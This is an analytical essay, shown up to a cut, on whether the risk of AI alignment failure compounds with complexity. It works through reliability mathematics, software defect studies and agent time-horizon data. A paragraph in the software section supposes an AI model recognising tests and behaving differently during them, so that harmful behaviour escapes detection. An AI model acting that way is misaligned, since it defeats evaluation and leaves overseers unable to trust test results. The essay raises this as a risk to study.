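# Do alignment failure risks compound multiplicatively with system complexity?

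## What does it mean to say that failure risks multiply?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. An alignment failure happens when a system acts against those intentions because of its goals or dispositions, rather than a lack of skill. For example, a chatbot has failed in alignment if it understands well enough what its user wants but works towards something else, whereas a chatbot that gets a sum wrong has made an ordinary error.

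A common argument about the danger of such failures is modelled on engineering. For an AI system to be safe, many requirements have to be met at once: training has to instil the intended goals, the goals have to survive in situations that training never covered, tests have to catch whatever went wrong, the people in charge have to act on the tests, and so on. Each requirement can fail, so adding one multiplies the chance that all of them are met by a factor below one. More complex systems have more requirements, and the conclusion is that risk compounds with complexity.

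For the multiplication to be correct, the system must need every item on the list, and the items must be independent, meaning that learning whether one held doesn't change the probability that the others did. If 24 requirements each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all 24 hold can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending only on how the requirements depend on each other.

### Successes multiply, failures nearly add

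People usually put the claim as "failure risks multiply", which is backwards if taken literally. Multiply two failure chances of 1% and the result is 0.01%, the chance that both parts fail. That number is smaller than either of the two, and it is good news for anyone who carries a spare. In a system that needs every part, the chances of success are what multiply. Engineers call this a series system, and the product rule for it is

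R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

where R₁ is the chance that part 1 works, R₂ the chance that part 2 works, and R the chance that the whole system works, always provided that the parts are independent. If each of n parts fails with the same probability q, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, the results compare with plain addition as follows.

| Parts, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that the system fails | Sum of the parts' failure chances |
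|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 300 | 95% | 300% |

If parts fail independently, the sum of their failure chances is close to the chance that at least one fails, as long as the sum is small. As the sum grows, the true chance falls further below it and levels off just under 100%. The sum is an upper bound on the risk from the parts even if their failures are not independent.

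The table also shows that, under the product rule, each new part adds less failure risk than the one before it, so risk does not "snowball" as a system grows. The first part adds one percentage point, while the 101st adds about 0.37 of a point, because in most cases something else has already gone wrong. Each part reduces the chance of success by the same proportion, 1% of whatever remains, so about 69 parts cut that chance in half. Failure risk would accelerate only if extra parts made the existing parts less reliable, and that claim needs separate evidence.

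The rule is most useful in reverse, for working out how reliable each part must be. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and that one with 300 works 5% of the time. Carhart then set a target failure rate of 5% for the whole missile, roughly the rate of aborted flights that air forces accepted for piloted aircraft, and calculated how often each part could fail. The limit was 1% of the time for each of five large components, but only 0.1% for each of fifty smaller ones.

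If each of the 24 requirements has a 95% chance of being met, the product rule gives a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of meeting them all. Raising that to 95% would take about 99.8% on each requirement, and even a 50% chance would take a little over 97%. The argument from complexity has force because a success rate that sounds high for one requirement can leave a low chance of meeting all of them.

### What complexity can count

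Writers who say that risk grows with complexity mean at least five different things by "complexity", so what the n in the formula counts depends on the writer.

The most literal measure of complexity is the number of parts, such as the components of a rocket or the separate models and programs in an AI product. Extra parts lower the system's reliability only if the system needs them to work. A backup generator is also an extra part, but it raises reliability.

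The number of safety requirements depends on how finely the analyst divides them, not on how many parts the system has. A machine with a million components might have four requirements or four hundred. This choice should not change the overall estimate. If one requirement has a 95% chance of holding and an analyst splits it into two independent halves, each half should get about 97.5%, so that the product is still about 95%. An analyst who gives each half 95% out of habit lowers the estimate to about 90% without any new evidence.

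A third thing to count is steps, such as the hundred successive actions an AI agent might take to complete a task. The natural measure here is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant and no mistake can be undone, the arithmetic is the same as for parts. Both assumptions are open to doubt, since an agent that has completed ninety steps may be good at the task, and so less likely to fail at the next one, and agents can notice errors and go back.

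The same formula applies to copies of a model in use. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million. Over a million independent conversations, the chance of at least one such event is 63%, the same as for a hundred parts at 1%. But copies of one design share its faults. By Carhart's account, about half of the German V-2 rockets that got off the ground successfully broke up in the air, and it took a study with some 300 launches to trace the trouble to a single aerodynamic deficiency. Treating each rocket as an independent draw would have revealed little about them.

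Finally, parts interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, so if failures start in pairs, they can grow much faster than the number of parts. Carhart attributed the complexity of missiles to both the number of parts and their many interactions, but the calculation that followed used only the number of parts. This is typical, because the product rule has no factor for interaction failures unless the analyst adds one. In an interaction failure, each part works as specified but the combination causes a failure.

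### Series, parallel and in between

Engineers draw these structures as reliability block diagrams. Each box is a part, and the system works if an unbroken path of working parts connects one end of the diagram to the other. In a series system, the boxes sit in a single row, so one failure breaks the path. In a parallel system, they sit on separate branches, so the system works if at least one part does.

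For a parallel system it is the failure chances that multiply:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* gives this formula for three components. A textbook chapter by Hillier (2021) illustrates the two-part version with a car that can stop using either its front disk brakes or its rear drum brakes. If each set works 95% of the time, independently, the car fails to stop in 0.25% of cases. If it needed both sets to stop, it would fail in nearly 10% of cases.

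Between these extremes lies the k-out-of-n system, which works when at least k of its n parts do. Hillier points out that it contains the other two as special cases: a series system needs n out of n, a parallel system 1 out of n. With independent parts that each work with probability p, its reliability is a sum over every number of working parts that is large enough:

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

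where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. Course notes from Auburn University work through a system of four units at 95% each that needs any two of them, and arrive at 99.95%. If one working unit were enough, the figure would be 99.999%. If the system needed all four, it would be 81%.

The same formula shows how much the argument from complexity depends on every requirement being necessary. If there are 24 independent requirements, each with a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 29%. The chance that at least 23 hold is 66%, and the chance that at least 22 hold is 88%. So if safety can survive the failure of any one or two requirements, the system will probably be safe, even though no single requirement has become more reliable. A list of alignment requirements should therefore come with reasons to think that each item is necessary and that nothing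 else would do its job if it failed.

A block diagram shows what a system needs in order to work, which may differ from its physical layout, and the same devices can call for different diagrams. Suppose either of two monitors can halt an AI system. The monitors are in parallel for catching misbehaviour, since one alarm is enough, but in series for avoiding needless shutdowns, since a false alarm from either one halts the system. Any claim about whether an extra part helps is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of failure.

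All three formulas assume that failures are independent, as do most routine calculations. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states this assumption for the series model. It also considers only the time up to the first failure, because its methods are for components that are not repaired.

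### Lusser's law

The product rule for series systems is often called Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser, and there are several accounts of its origin. In the popular one, repeated by Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, Wernher von Braun's wartime group was developing the V-1 missile, and the first ten all failed despite high-quality parts. Lusser, in this account a mathematician brought in as a consultant, quickly derived the rule. A US military handbook hosted by NAVSEA, the navy's ship-systems command, also places the work in von Braun's V-1 team but credits the theory to Erich Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ.

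Parts of this cannot be right. Von Braun's project was the V-2 rocket, whereas the V-1 was a pilotless flying bomb from the Fieseler company. Lusser was one of the V-1's designers, not an outside consultant. The main fault he found was a wing spar too weak for its load, and the design worked once the engineers had fixed it, which makes the episode an odd origin for a law about many small risks accumulating.

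Carhart counts two successes in the V-2's first eighteen launches, or 11%, against a reliability of 75 or 80% in combat some two years later. The rocket had about 30,000 parts. If they had all been independent and in series, a success rate of 11% would put the average part's chance of failure near one in 14,000, and a rate of 75% would put it near one in 100,000. The calculation shows how reliable the parts of a large series system have to be. It is less accurate as an account of how the V-2 improved, because the engineers found particular faults, such as the one that broke rockets up in flight, and made some 62,000 changes during production, rather than making every part seven times better.

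Applying the product rule also requires a probability for each part, which is hard to estimate. After the Second World War, American teams fired 68 captured V-2s, and 36 failed. The teams established the cause of only six of those failures. If it is this hard to trace failures to a part in hardware that can be built and launched by the dozen, a figure such as 95% for an alignment requirement can hardly be more than a judgement.

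Lusser later applied the rule to space travel. Reid Collins, a former television correspondent, recalled in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* an interview from the mid-1950s, when Lusser headed the reliability section at von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama. Lusser told him that "man can never go to the moon", because too much could go wrong. The first landing came in July 1969, six months after Lusser died. Writing almost half a century after the interview, Collins argued that Lusser deserved more attention because two of the five space shuttles had been lost. Neither the Moon landings nor the shuttle losses affect the rule itself, but six successful landings mean that some input to Lusser's forecast was wrong. Either the parts became far more reliable than he thought possible, or the missions did not need every part to work.

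### Multiplying without independence

There is a version of the multiplication that needs no assumption about independence. The chain rule of probability states that

P(all hold) = P(1 holds) × P(2 holds, given that 1 held) × P(3 holds, given that 1 and 2 held) × …

and so on to the end of the list. Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that others have happened. The chain rule is always exact. The product rule is what remains when every conditional probability equals the plain one, which is just what independence means. So a critic who says "you can't multiply these numbers, they are correlated" is half right. One can always multiply, but the numbers have to be conditional ones, and the 24th factor then has to answer an awkward question: how likely is this requirement to hold in a world where the other 23 already have?

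Suppose we don't know which of two equally likely worlds we are in. In the good world, alignment is fairly tractable and each of the 24 requirements has a 99% chance of holding. In the bad world, each has a 91% chance. Each requirement therefore has a 95% chance overall, and the requirements are independent within each world. The probability that all 24 hold is 79% in the good world and 10% in the bad one, which averages to about 44%, compared with 29% from the product rule.

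The chain rule shows where the extra probability comes from. The first requirement has a 95% chance of holding. If it holds, that is slight evidence for the good world, so the second has a 95.2% chance. After ten successes, the good world has a probability of 70%, and the next requirement has a 96.6% chance. By the 24th requirement, the chance is 98%. A forecaster who assigns 95% to every requirement ignores the evidence the earlier successes would provide.

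A little dependence is enough to do this. In the example, the correlation between any two requirements is about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Two given requirements fail together in 0.41% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. That difference moves the answer by fifteen percentage points across 24 requirements, but an engineer who looked at one pair at a time would need a great many trials to notice it.

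The dependence also has to come from uncertainty that the requirements share. Suppose instead that twelve requirements are known to have a 99% chance of holding, the other twelve are known to have a 91% chance, and all are independent. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 24 hold is 28.6%, slightly below the 29.2% for equal requirements. The chance is 44% when all 24 have the same chance of holding and it is equally likely to be 99% or 91%.

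### How far dependence can move the answer

If nothing at all is known about dependence, the individual probabilities still confine the answer. The limits go back to George Boole and bear the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper limit on the probability that every requirement holds is the probability of the least likely one. The two are equal when all the other requirements hold whenever the least likely one does. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure chances. If those total 30%, the chance that nothing fails is at least 70%.

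For two requirements that each hold 95% of the time, the chance that both hold is between 90% and 95%. The product rule gives 90.25%, so dependence between the requirements makes little difference. For ten requirements, the limits are 50% and 95%. For 24, the failure chances add up to 120%, so the lower limit is zero, while the upper limit is still 95%. The chance is 95% under perfect dependence, where one underlying fact determines whether all 24 hold or fail together. It is zero if, for example, exactly one requirement fails in 80% of cases and exactly two fail in the other 20%, with the failing requirements chosen at random. Each requirement then still holds 95% of the time, but at least one fails in every case.

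Which side of the product rule is more plausible? Three mathematicians in and around Boeing's research laboratories gave a condition that settles the direction. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, gave the definition, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) brought it into the journals. Write Xᵢ = 1 if part i works and Xᵢ = 0 if it fails. The parts are associated if

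Cov[F(X₁, …, Xₙ), G(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when another part starts working. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. In words, any two measures of how well things are going must not pull against each other.

The main consequence takes only a few lines. Let F be X₁, and let G be the product X₂X₃…Xₙ, which equals 1 only if parts 2 to n all work. Neither decreases when a part starts working, so their covariance is at least zero, and therefore

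P(all n work) ≥ P(part 1 works) × P(parts 2 to n all work)

Repeating the step on parts 2 to n splits off one factor at a time, until the right-hand side is the product of the parts' separate chances of success. So a series system of associated parts is at least as likely to work as the product rule implies. Esary and colleagues also show that if the parts' successes are associated, so are their failures. The same steps then show that the chance of all n parts failing is at least the product of their separate failure chances.

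Simple rules make association easy to recognise without checking every pair of functions. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never decrease as the members of an associated set increase. Suppose that whether each requirement holds depends on a few shared factors, such as the developers' skill, the time they have and the soundness of the training method, along with some chance specific to that requirement. If all of these are independent and no shared factor helps one requirement while harming another, the requirements are associated, and the product rule gives a lower bound on the probability that they all hold. The example of the good and bad worlds meets these conditions.

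The condition can fail when meeting one requirement harms another. A developer might have enough effort for thorough work on only some of the items, so that care spent on one leaves less for another. Training a model to be more obedient might make it less willing to refuse a harmful order. Statisticians call the opposite condition negative association. *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, by Joag-Dev and Proschan, shows that it arises in sampling without replacement, where drawing one item leaves fewer chances for the rest. A fixed budget works in much the same way. Under negative association, the probability that all the requirements hold is at most the product of their individual probabilities.

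Checking the requirements two at a time is not enough either. Suppose that two of them each hold or fail on a separate fair coin toss, and that a third holds when exactly one of the first two does. Each holds half the time, and any two of the three are independent. The product rule would give a one-in-eight chance that all three hold, but that never happens, because the third fails whenever the first two both hold. Esary and colleagues prove that a covariance of zero or more guarantees association when there are only two parts. With three or more, pairwise covariances don't guarantee it, and someone has to understand the mechanism.

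They themselves applied the result to systems that are neither purely series nor purely parallel. They call a system coherent if one more working part can never make it fail, if it works when every part works, and if it fails when every part fails. Any coherent system can be redrawn as a series of parallel groups, where each group is a minimal set of parts whose joint failure brings the system down. Multiplying the reliabilities of the groups gives a lower limit for the reliability of the whole system, even though the groups may share parts. For a system that needs two of three independent parts at 95%, the limit at any given moment is 99.25% and the true figure is 99.28%. The result covers a wide range of machines, including some with repair, but the lower limit is not guaranteed when a component that works exactly as intended can cause a failure, because the system is then not coherent.

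### The asymmetry

The two inequalities mean that positive dependence, the tendency of parts to succeed together and fail together, makes it more likely both that all parts work and that all parts fail. It therefore makes a series system more reliable, because that system works only if every part works, but makes a parallel system less reliable, because that system fails only if every part fails.

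We can compare the 24 requirements with three hypothetical safeguards under the same three assumptions about dependence. Each safeguard works 95% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm.

| Dependence | All 24 requirements hold | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 29% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Even chance of a good world (99% each) or a bad one (91% each) | 44% | about 1 in 2,700 |
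| Perfect dependence | 95% | 1 in 20 |

Moving down the table, the chance that everything on the list works triples, while the chance that all the safeguards fail becomes 400 times higher. In the bottom row, three safeguards protect no better than one. Carhart's advice to fit a missile with two guidance systems also assumes that failures are independent. Two systems that are each 75% reliable are 94% reliable in parallel only under that assumption, and the second system gives no protection against a shared fault that disables both.

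Plans for safe AI usually contain both a list of things that must go right and some backstops in case they do not. Someone who assumes that all the failures are independent will tend to be too pessimistic about the list and too optimistic about the backstops, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

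## Do software defects grow faster than the software?

In the calculations so far, each part's chance of failing doesn't depend on how many other parts there are. Software offers a way to check that assumption. Researchers have been relating the size of programs to the number of defects in them since 1971, when Akiyama published what *Software Metrics* calls the first model of this kind. A defect, or fault, is an ordinary mistake in a program's code, so the evidence in this section concerns complexity in general, not AI systems with the wrong goals.

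If every line of code is equally likely to contain a mistake, whatever else is in the program, then defects grow in proportion to size and the defect density (defects per thousand lines) stays constant. If new lines also cause trouble for old ones, defects grow faster than the program. If they grow more slowly, the density falls. A power law covers all three cases:

D = a × Sᵇ

where D is the expected number of defects, S the size in lines, and a sets the starting level. Defects are proportional to size if b is 1, grow faster than size if b is above 1, and grow more slowly if b is below 1. Doubling the size multiplies the defects by 2ᵇ.

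If defects are individually rare and arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is exp(−D), where D is the expected number of defects. This is the product rule for a very large number of parts, each with a very small chance of being faulty. For example, a 1,000-line program with 0.1 expected defects has about a 90% chance of having none.

| Exponent b | Expected defects in 10,000 lines | Chance of none | Expected defects in 100,000 lines | Chance of none |
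|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 73% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.25 | 1.8 | 17% | 32 | practically zero |

A low exponent delays the first defect but does not prevent it. Anyone who needs a flawless program has reason to keep it small, even if defects grow more slowly than size.

Real defects cluster, however, which makes exp(−D) too pessimistic. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) examined a telecommunications framework of 174 classes, the units into which programmers divide object-oriented code. Its developers had traced users' failures to 192 faults, or 1.1 per class. At that average, the Poisson formula predicts 58 classes without a fault, but 104 had none. Differences in length explain only some of this kind of clustering. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton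 and Ohlsson, 2000) studied two releases of an Ericsson telephone-switching system and found that a fifth of the modules had 60% of the faults from testing but 30% of the code. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the analysis on five later releases of an Ericsson product and found that the fifth of the modules with the most faults had 63 to 80% of the faults and 23 to 32% of the code.

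### Are short modules worse?

Most of the research compares modules within a program, and much of it points to an exponent below 1. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982; journal version 1984) analysed a medium-sized satellite software project, and *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) tabulates its results for 370 modules. The 258 modules of up to 50 lines had 16 defects per thousand lines, those of 151 to 200 lines had 7.6, and the three longest had 6.4. At these rates, a 50-line module has 0.8 defects and a 200-line module has 1.5, so four times the code comes with less than twice the defects.

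Other researchers found that defect density fell and then rose as components grew, which suggested a best size in between. Les Hatton proposed a psychological explanation in a 1997 article that *Software errors and working memory* (Branwen, 2012) quotes at length. Hatton argued that as long as a component fits into a programmer's short-term memory, its defects grow only with the logarithm of its size. Beyond that point, which he put at 200 to 400 lines, they grow with the square of its size. By his estimate, 1,000 lines of code would have about 25 defects if split into five components of 200 lines, but 150 if split into fifty components of 20 lines. The standard advice to break programs into small pieces would then be harmful. However, the logarithmic rule cannot hold for very small components, since it would give a thousand one-line components no defects.

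Malaiya describes the same U-shape with a formula that doesn't depend on a theory of memory:

density = k₁/s + k₂ + k₃ × s

Here s is the length of a module in lines. Each module has k₁ defects however short it is, for example in its connections to other modules. Each line adds k₂ defects, plus a number that grows with the lines already in the module, at a rate set by k₃. The number of defects per line is lowest at s = √(k₁/k₃). In a program made of very short modules, the k₁ defects are repeated many times, while in very long modules the k₃ term dominates.

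El-Emam and colleagues objected that the falling part of the curve can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose that every module has two defects regardless of its length. A 20-line module then has a density of 100 per thousand lines and a 200-line module has a density of 10. The plot slopes steeply downwards although length has no effect on defects, because size is on one axis and in the denominator of the other. If size and defects are unrelated, the correlation between density and size is approximately

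r ≈ −V_S / √(V_D² + V_S²)

where V_S and V_D are the standard deviations of size and defects, each divided by its mean. If the two vary equally in this sense, the correlation is −0.71.

Their medical example shows how misleading this can be. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes smoked. But dividing the death rate by packs per day and plotting the result against packs per day produces a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at about three quarters of a pack. Someone who interpreted this curve the way software researchers had interpreted their own plots would conclude that light smokers should smoke more.

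If the curve rises because code above a certain size overloads programmers' memory, faults should become more common above that size. El-Emam and colleagues tested this separately in three commercial systems of 83, 174 and 69 classes, counting only faults that had caused failures for users. They compared statistical models with and without a size threshold and found no threshold in any system. Earlier researchers had also proposed suspiciously varied optimal sizes, from 25 executable lines to 877.

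This rules out the optimal size, but defects could still grow with module size at an exponent below 1. If defects were proportional to size and researchers had counted them all, density would show no trend, so a falling curve does suggest that defects grow more slowly than modules do. But it doesn't show whether they grow slowly or not at all, or that merging two modules would remove any defects. Selecting only some modules can also produce the slope. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only modules with at least one reported fault, so a ten-line module in their sample cannot have a density below 100 faults per thousand lines.

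El Emam later joined a study of classes in four large programs (Mozilla, Cn3d, JBoss and Eclipse). *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship* (Koru, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) found that larger classes were more prone to defects, but less than proportionally. For Mozilla and Eclipse, Koru and colleagues calculated that inspectors who spent 80% of their effort on 100-line classes and the rest on 1,000-line classes would do more than twice as well as inspectors who did the opposite. If effort is proportional to the lines inspected, a class ten times as long must have less than three times as many defects, which means an exponent below about 0.46.

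Not all the evidence agrees. In the sample of Galinac Grbac and colleagues, the correlation between a module's length and its number of faults was only 0.06 to 0.37, so length was a poor guide to where the faults were. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) instead divided the number of mistakes of a given type by the number of places where that type could occur. In version 2.4.1 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, this rate was lowest in the shortest functions, at 0.49%, compared with 1.05% in functions of 72 to 137 lines and 0.77% in the longest. The exponent for modules is probably below 1 in many programs, but it is not the same for all software. The Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) argues that people are no nearer to understanding what drives software reliability than they were at the end of the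 1970s.

### One system as it grows

Even a firm result about modules would not answer the question about whole systems, because a program can grow by adding modules instead of lengthening existing ones. If it has m modules of length s, the power law gives m × a × sᵇ defects in total. Doubling m then doubles this total whatever the value of b, and interactions between modules can add more defects. Following a single system as it grows therefore gives better evidence.

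Two studies have tracked faults in Linux across its releases. In 2001 Chou and colleagues used an automatic scanner to look for certain types of mistake in its source code, from version 1.0 to 2.4.1. Palix and colleagues built their own version of the scanner and applied it to the releases from December 2003 to July 2011. They searched for twelve types of mistake, such as using memory after releasing it or failing to release a lock, and confirmed 3,146 faults by hand. Because a scanner reads all the code, these counts do not depend on how often anyone runs that code.

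In the first period, the code grew by a factor of more than 17 and the faults by a factor of more than 33, so faults grew roughly as code size to the power of 1.2. In the second period, the code grew by 160% but the faults by only 12.5%, which gives an exponent of about 0.12 and a 57% fall in fault density. The two scanners differed, but each trend comes from a single team's method, so that difference can hardly explain the reversal.

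Programmers had not stopped making mistakes. Palix and colleagues found that they introduced faults at an increasing rate, but removed them slightly faster still. A simple relation from the mathematics of queues makes the mechanism clear. If the numbers are stable,

faults present ≈ faults introduced per year × average years until removal

If a system gains 100 faults a year and each lasts two and a half years on average, it will contain about 250 at any time, whether it has one million lines of code or ten million. Size matters only if it changes how quickly faults are added or how long they last. In Linux 2.6, the average fault survived for between 2.5 and 3 years, but types likely to have a visible effect lasted as little as one year. Fault rates also depended on how much attention the code received. Chou and colleagues had reported that code for hardware devices had up to seven times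 as many faults of some types as other code. That finding prompted a lot of work on device code, and by late 2006 its fault rate was no worse than average.

New components still added faults. The btrfs file system had 36 faults that the scanner could detect when it joined the kernel, and fewer than ten two years later. If a system adds components faster than its maintainers can repair them, its fault density could therefore rise, as it did in early Linux, even if the relationship between complexity and faults stays the same.

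The scanner could find only mistakes that are recognisable in the code. In larger projects, a larger share of errors usually comes from requirements and design, according to O'Reilly's *Effect of Project Size on Errors*, an excerpt from the programming handbook *Code Complete*. The code may do exactly what its designer specified when the specification itself is wrong. The falling defect density in Linux is not evidence that errors of this type became rarer, and it does not rule out features that work separately but conflict when combined.

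### Why a defect is not a failure

A failure occurs when a running program does something wrong. The Shape of Code's *impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) points out that a user experiences a fault only if a programmer has made a mistake and someone uses the program in a way that triggers it. Hatton warned that nobody had used some of the systems that were apparently near-perfect.

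Defects differ enormously in how often users trigger them. In 1984 Adams, working with data from IBM, modelled each defect as causing problems at random with its own characteristic rate. A small proportion of the defects caused most of the failures, and most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a few high-rate defects early in a product's life. If the defects act independently, the failure rate of a program is a sum,

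λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D

where λᵢ is the rate at which defect i causes failures. Imagine a program with 100 defects. Two of them each cause a failure once a year, and each of the other 98 does so once in 5,000 years. The program fails about 2.02 times a year. Removing the 98 rare defects would cut that by 1%, while removing the two common ones would cut it by 99%. The number of defects tells a user almost nothing about the risk.

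Fenton and Ohlsson found a case of this in the Ericsson system. Modules that had no faults after release accounted for 93% of the faults found in testing for one release and 77% for the other. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* connects this result to Adams's and warns against using defects found before release to measure the quality that users experience. A module with many such defects may be badly written, or its testers may have been thorough.

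The result did not replicate well. According to Galinac Grbac and colleagues, the equivalent figures were 13 to 36% in an earlier replication and 2 to 26% in their own. In both, modules that did badly in testing tended to do badly later. Their data stopped at tests on customers' sites, before normal operation began. None of the three studies recorded how much effort went into testing each module, so a high defect count could reflect either poor code or good testing. The benefit of testing is clearer for the system as a whole. In the original study, engineers found about six faults per thousand lines before release, and 0.27 and 0.63 per thousand afterwards.

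Defect counts therefore tend to overstate the risk to one ordinary user, but rare defects can matter when software runs on many machines or comes under attack. A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine does so about once a week across 260,000 machines. An attacker can also look for the rare conditions that trigger a defect and create them every time. Palix and colleagues rated one type of mistake as low-impact because it was likely to cause a crash only in exceptional conditions, yet an attacker had used a mistake of that type to take full control of a computer.

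### From written code to trained networks

AI products contain much ordinary software, such as the code that gives a model access to files or stops it when a monitor raises an alarm. The findings about defects apply directly to that code, although none of these studies measured code written by AI. Writing code faster with AI could introduce more faults per year, while automated review could get them fixed sooner. The net effect would depend on which change was larger.

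The neural network at the centre of the product, however, has no obvious equivalent of S. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical parameters together, and nobody writes them one by one with some chance of a mistake in each. We therefore have no reason to expect a constant number of defects per million parameters, or to apply an exponent from Mozilla or Linux to a larger model. A network also has no separately written modules. A Linux maintainer can fix a faulty line and leave the rest of the code unchanged. When developers train a model out of one bad behaviour, they adjust parameters that also affect other behaviours, so the repair is harder to confine and its side effects are harder to check.

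The balance between introducing and removing defects does apply to AI models. Developers test models, find unwanted behaviour and train against it, so how much remains depends on how well they do this as well as on the model's size or complexity. The difference between a defect and a failure also applies, because a model that would respond badly to a million strange requests that nobody makes may cause less harm than one that responds badly to a single common request.

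However, Adams's reasoning is less reassuring for alignment failures than for programming errors. A defect in ordinary code usually has the same trigger in a test as in use, so testers who imitate real use tend to find the defects that cause the most failures. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it, a harmful behaviour may be rare in testing and common afterwards. Developers would then no longer find the most damaging problems first.

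## Do errors compound as AI agents take more steps?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results. If the product rule applies to those steps and each succeeds with probability p, the agent completes a task of N steps with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, it would complete 0.004% of tasks with 1,000 steps.

Researchers have now compared this model with tens of thousands of agent runs. They measured how ordinary task errors, such as wrong sums and broken code, accumulate over a long run. They did not measure alignment failures, such as an agent coming to act on the wrong goals.

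### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that pᴺ roughly fits METR's data if N counts minutes of human work. The agent then has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of the task, however far it has got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

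S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one in four chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also predicts that the horizon for any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 137 and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a ratio of 0.18, so GPT-5 was failing on short tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict from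 its 50% horizon.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent has to get right, and that current agents recover poorly from mistakes. Humans did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

### The case for a falling hazard

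In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans.

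On 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The value of k also hardly changed from older models to newer ones. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

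METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), where β sets how steeply success declines. It fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The choice matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far away from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the curves give these figures:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
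| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 6 minutes | 0.08 seconds | 31% |

The two middle rows agree on two-hour and eight-hour tasks but differ by a factor of twelve on the 99% horizon. The gap was wider in Hamilton's fits, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's and that the data can't show which is right. The 99% horizon in the last row, which uses the human value of k, is absurd because no meaningful task takes a human 0.08 seconds. Extrapolating from a 50% horizon could be wrong by an order of magnitude, so someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time will have to test it on many short tasks.

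### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard can also arise just because tasks differ in difficulty, so it does not necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work.

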